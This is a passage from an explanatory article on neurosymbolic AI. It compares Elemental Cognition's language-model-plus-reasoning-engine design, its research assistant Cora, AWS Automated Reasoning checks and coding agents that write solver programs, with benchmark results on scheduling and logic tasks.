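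Later in the year, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, tested thirteen models on 1,132 scheduling problems at their default settings and without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with 56% valid schedules. It solved 73 of 80 nurse rosters from one collection and 44 of 69 from another, but none of the 18 hardest in the second collection. On a matched set of 470 problems, its schedules were valid 84% of the time when the description was plain, but 61.5% when the researchers varied the names, phrasing and order of the constraints without changing the problem. Such changes don't affect a solver as long as they don't affect the translation of the problem into formal constraints.

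The time a model spends reasoning probably matters even more. In the tests by Sharma and Sharma, GPT-5.4 solved none of the 80 rosters in the first collection. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, produced valid rosters in 86% of 500 cases and solved 73% of a set of hard logic-grid puzzles. The two tests used different rosters, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the open-weight reasoning models that Amonkar and colleagues studied also did well unaided. When these models reached a complete answer that the researchers could check, it was wrong only 2% to 13% of the time, depending on the model.

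Language models working alone have therefore closed much of the gap in validity since GPT-4, and none of these scheduling tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. At 86% validity, about one roster in seven still breaks a rule. A short checking program could catch those failures, but it could not show that a valid roster is also the cheapest, as the solver's proof does.

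## How the design differs from retrieval and tool use

When Elemental Cognition published its papers in 2024, developers already had two common ways to make a language model more reliable. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it writes an answer. Tool use lets the model call an outside program, such as a search engine, code interpreter or solver, when it decides to. Both add something to the model, as the LLM sandwich does, but they differ from it in what produces the answer, whether the system can skip the formal step, and what a person can check afterwards.

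Suppose a hospital connects its staffing handbook to a RAG chatbot, and the ward manager asks for next week's roster. A search program finds the pages on night shifts and rest days, and the language model reads them and writes a roster. The search gives the model better information, but the model still does all the inference. The manager can confirm that a rule the chatbot quotes is in the handbook, but she has to go through the roster herself to find out whether it obeys all the rules.

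Elemental Cognition argued that neither RAG, nor fine-tuning a model, nor prompting it to reason step by step could match the benefits of a reasoning engine. The company's 2024 comparison supports the argument about RAG, at least for the models of the time. GPT-4 broke the business rules even though they were in its prompt, and retrieval could have supplied nothing more.

A chatbot with access to a solver can do much better. If it writes a correct program, runs it and copies out the result, the manager gets a roster backed by the same proof as the sandwich's. But the model usually decides whether to call the solver, what to send it and how to use the reply. It may treat a small change as easy and write the new roster itself. The manager would have to check the log to see whether it used the solver. Even if it did, the program may differ from the one that produced last week's roster.

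In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained language models by rewarding them for using solvers well over several rounds of calls. This substantially improved the models' results on logic tasks, including kinds that were not in the training data. But such training doesn't guarantee that a model will use the solver well every time.

In the sandwich, the engine's step is fixed. The language model can still misread a request or misreport the answer, but it is never supposed to produce a roster. Afterwards, the manager can trace the answer to rules that are the same for every request.

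Developers can also build a tool-using system that must use the solver, which comes close to the same design. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes one example, the Program-Aided Language (PAL) model, in which a language model converts a task into Python code, the code solves it, and a language model puts the solution back into words. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet similarly count retrieval and tool calling as neurosymbolic only if the model produces something formal, such as a query or program, that a separate procedure executes or checks.

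Another option is to enforce rules from outside the model. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a "Verification Sandwich" that translates an agent's written instructions into Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. A parser checks the translation for errors and contradictions, and a language model judges whether it preserves the meaning. When the agent runs, a separate policy engine applies the rules to its actions. The agent cannot skip that step, but the engine only limits what the agent may do and does not work out the best plan.

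### Cora, where the design meets retrieval

Elemental Cognition used retrieval in Cora, its research assistant, which answers questions whose evidence is scattered across many documents. In *Multi-step Inference over Unstructured Data*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) give an example from economics. They asked GPT-4 how falling growth in an emerging-market country with high inflation would likely affect nominal bond yields, the return on bonds before adjusting for inflation. GPT-4 suggested that two conditions that could not both be true might cancel each other out, and it treated closely linked factors as independent.

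Cora does much of its work before anyone asks a question. Small language models read a collection of documents and extract concepts and the relations between them, which the system stores in a searchable index. From one medical sentence, for example, the models extract the claim that the protein IL-33 activates the NF-κB signalling pathway by binding to a particular receptor.

When the bond question arrives, another language model picks out the starting concepts, falling growth and high inflation, and the target, bond yields. A program then looks for chains of causes, working forward from the starting concepts and backward from the target until the chains meet. The program is based on A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that always extends the partial path n with the lowest value of

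f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the path so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. A route planner might use straight-line distance for h. Cora uses a language model, which estimates which chains are likely to connect.

Ordinary A* is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost path if h never overestimates the remaining cost. A language model's estimate offers no such guarantee. Cora also tries to find all the important chains rather than the lowest-cost path, though there is no proof that it has found them all. It prefers longer chains because they show more of the mechanism.

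The program next fits each link into a general model of causation that the company wrote in Cogent. An "influence" connects two quantities that move in the same direction or in opposite directions. A "trigger" starts from a state, such as high inflation, and changes another state or a quantity. The finished graph is a logic program, which the reasoning engine runs to work out the combined effect on yields. A language model then writes the report from the engine's proof, with citations. The user can delete a link or change its weight and run the engine again.

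A simplified version shows how much depends on the graph. Suppose Cora finds three chains:

- High inflation leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which pushes yields up.
- Falling growth leads the central bank to cut interest rates, which pushes yields down.
- Falling growth widens the budget deficit, so lenders demand higher yields.

If the chains had weights of +2, −3 and +2 (invented numbers) and the engine added them, the total would be 1, so yields should rise. If the language models had missed the deficit chain, the total would be −1 and yields should fall. The engine would have reasoned correctly from its graph in both cases.

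In Cora, language models supply much of the content that the engine reasons over. They extract relations from texts and select which chains are promising enough to follow. People still have some control, since they wrote the general causal model, an expert can refine a template for recurring questions, and a user can check any link against its source. But nobody approves all the extracted facts in advance, the way a manager can approve the rules for a roster, and a user cannot inspect a missing link. The guarantee is weaker because the engine's conclusion follows from a graph that may be wrong or incomplete.

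The company's preliminary test of Cora used 25 questions based on ones medical researchers had asked. Kalyanpur and colleagues compared Cora with GPT-4 Turbo, which had no search system, and two RAG products: Perplexity, which searches the web, and Elicit, which searches scientific papers. Experts judged each claim in the answers. A claim was "justified" if it correctly paraphrased a real source.

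| | GPT-4 Turbo | Perplexity | Elicit | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 3.52 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 5.04 |
| Citations that were not real scholarly sources | 42.86% | 0% | 3.82% | 0% |
| Claims with a real citation | 47.73% | 22.22% | 95.96% | 100% |
| Claims justified by their source | 25.00% | 21.11% | 82.83% | 93.65% |
| Claims both justified and relevant | 23.86% | 10.00% | 69.70% | 84.92% |

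Cora made 126 claims, an average of 5.04 per answer, and 8 of them were not justified. Elicit made 99 claims, 17 of them unjustified. Elicit is the most useful comparison because it was also built for scientific research. Cora's lead over it is encouraging, though the test was small.

Part of that lead may reflect how easily the experts could check Cora's claims, which is valuable to a scientist but different from accuracy. The experts had at most five minutes to verify each claim. Cora highlighted the relevant passage, whereas the researchers say that the other products left the expert to search the whole paper for evidence. A correct claim that was hard to trace could therefore have counted against Elicit.

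The test also provides little evidence about the reasoning engine. It measured whether individual claims matched their sources, and the researchers had no reference answers to compare the conclusions against. A system could score perfectly and still give the wrong weight to the causes of a change in bond yields.

### Logic as a checker

Amazon places formal logic after the language model. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the service extracts logical rules and variables from it. The customer reviews these using a report that links each one to the original text, then tests them on sample questions and answers.

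Once the policy is in use, a chatbot writes its answer in the usual way. Other language models translate the question and answer into the policy's variables, and a logic program checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. If confidence in the translation is below a set threshold, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous and gives no verdict, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Byron Cook, the AWS vice-president behind much of this work, considers that a strength. His *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025) contrasts tools that return "I don't know" with language models that make something up.

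AWS's guarantee has much the same gap as Elemental Cognition's. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. But according to the documentation, a valid result covers only the parts of the answer that the policy's variables capture. In the documentation's example, the service might find "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

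In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, Cook says the checks can verify accuracy by "up to 99%" but doesn't describe a test behind the figure. He also says that translating into logic and getting groups of people to agree on what their rules mean are among the field's biggest challenges.

A checker suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether an employee qualifies for parental leave. It is less suited to building a roster, because it can reject a bad roster but the language model has to propose the next one. When 86% of a model's rosters are valid, as in one of the 2026 tests described earlier, a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 98% if failures were independent. But failures probably cluster on the hardest rosters, where a second attempt is also likely to fail.

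Amazon's checks also return findings without blocking an answer, so the application's developer has to decide whether to show it, have the model rewrite it or ask the user for more information. This makes the checks easy to add to an existing chatbot, whereas Elemental Cognition's customers had to build an application around the engine.

### Do coding agents make the platform unnecessary?

The more serious challenge to Elemental Cognition's platform comes from language models that write a solver program, run it and correct their own mistakes. If a general-purpose coding agent can do this for any problem, a customer may not need a special language or a company to maintain it.

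In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) found that solvers helped when a problem had explicit rules and many possible solutions. On logic-grid puzzles, GPT-4o solved 28.2% by reasoning in words and 71.7% by writing code for a constraint solver, after seeing one example of the style. On the hard puzzles, its score rose from 8.9% to 62.1%. But on deductions from ordinary prose, writing a logic program cut its score from 81.8% to 27.4%, because the prose left too much unstated. Rosters and airline fares meet the conditions for using a solver much better than the medical papers that Cora reads.

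Later models did far better when they could run their code and revise it. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Python environment, a constraint solver and fewer than 50 lines of guidance. The agent solved all 101 problems in a standard collection in each of three runs, taking 52 seconds on average. The best earlier method, which used an older model and a fixed sequence of steps, had solved 70%, but on the uncorrected version of the collection.

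The corrections matter to the comparison with Cogent. Before the test, Szeider clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and fixed 19 of the reference models. One statement, for a route-planning problem, didn't specify whether to round or truncate the distances, and the choice could change the best route. If nearly a third of the problems in a published collection need clarification, a ward's rules probably will too. An agent can guess the intended meaning, but someone who knows the ward has to say which reading is right.

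In *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026), the same type of agent wrote programs in answer set programming, the formalism that underlies Cogent. It solved all 128 problems in every run, including two versions of nurse rostering. The answers came from running the saved programs, so the agent had to use the solver. This is strong evidence that a general agent can write the kind of logic that the company's compiler produces. It is less conclusive for real businesses, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the problems, and each one had a clear statement and a known answer format.

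Models can also write longer sets of rules. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave each model an empty file, a solver and an hour to write rules that answer questions about images from ready-made descriptions of their contents. On a test with real photographs, human-written rules scored 77.5%. Rules from three of the four leading models scored between 92.8% and 98.8%, while GPT-5's scored 41.8%.

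The models in that test had 100 worked examples to correct their rules against, and few wards could supply that many rosters with known best answers. The rules that models write may also be hard to review. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 343 rules for the photographs, compared with 57 in the handwritten version.

Realistic scheduling problems remain harder. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six industrial problems, with one attempt each and no chance to fix errors. The models formulated the four simpler problems correctly in 97.2% of runs. On two detailed models of an automated warehouse, each with more than 2,000 constraints, the rates fell to 44.4% and 14.8%.

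Those rates exclude coding mistakes, which the researchers fixed before judging the formulation. Before these repairs, 59.3% of programs ran correctly in the best arrangement, in which one agent formulated the problem and others wrote the code. Of the 104 incorrect programs, 89 failed obviously, either stopping with an error or producing unusable output. An agent that could rerun its code would probably fix many of these, and newer models may do better. Trying again is cheap, at about $0.30 to $1 per program. But Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues point out that outside a test, users have no reference answer to check the result against.

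Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) raises a more fundamental objection than the present ability of coding agents. It argues that built-in human knowledge helps AI systems at first and then holds them back, as it did in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, a hand-built language and hand-written rules are a temporary advantage at best.

The objection applies less to Elemental Cognition's solver, which is a search program, because Sutton names search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation. It applies more to the company's scheme for representing the meaning of sentences and to the causal model in Cora, because both build in people's ideas about how language and causes work. Cyc, which Scientific American cites as an early attempt of this kind, has accumulated more than 25 million common-sense statements since 1984.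 The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

Fare rules and rest periods are different because they are decisions, not theories about the world. An airline's limit on the number of stops applies because the airline set it, and computing cannot discover a better version. The rules of chess stayed the same while chess programs changed enormously in the period Sutton describes. According to Scientific American, Stockfish, the best chess program, still combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of permitted moves. More capable models can make it easier to identify and write down an organisation's rules, but the organisation still has to decide what they are.

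This is also the best reply to the case for coding agents. Suppose an agent formulates a ward's rules correctly 97% of the time and formulates them again for each of 1,000 requests. About 30 answers will rest on wrong rules, possibly with a different mistake each time. With a fixed specification, people can review the rules once, test them against old rosters and correct an error for every later request. A mistake they miss will affect every request that depends on the wrong rule, but it will stay in one place where someone can find it. The language model still has to translate each new request, which is a much smaller job than translating all the rules.

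A hospital could, however, keep its rules fixed without Elemental Cognition's platform. It could ask a coding agent to write an answer set program once, have someone review it, and then let the chatbot only add facts and call the solver. That would reproduce most of the sandwich with free software. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs* lists as an open question whether such systems need hand-built structures for each new field. They may need little hand-building, judging by Szeider's agent, which needed only new written instructions and a different software library to move from constraint programming to logic programs.

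The platform would still offer the readability of Cogent. A coding agent can also explain its program in plain English, but that explanation is another translation and may not match the code, whereas the compiler works directly from the Cogent sentences. How useful this is depends on whether managers catch more mistakes in Cogent than in a well-commented logic program, which a fairly simple experiment could measure.
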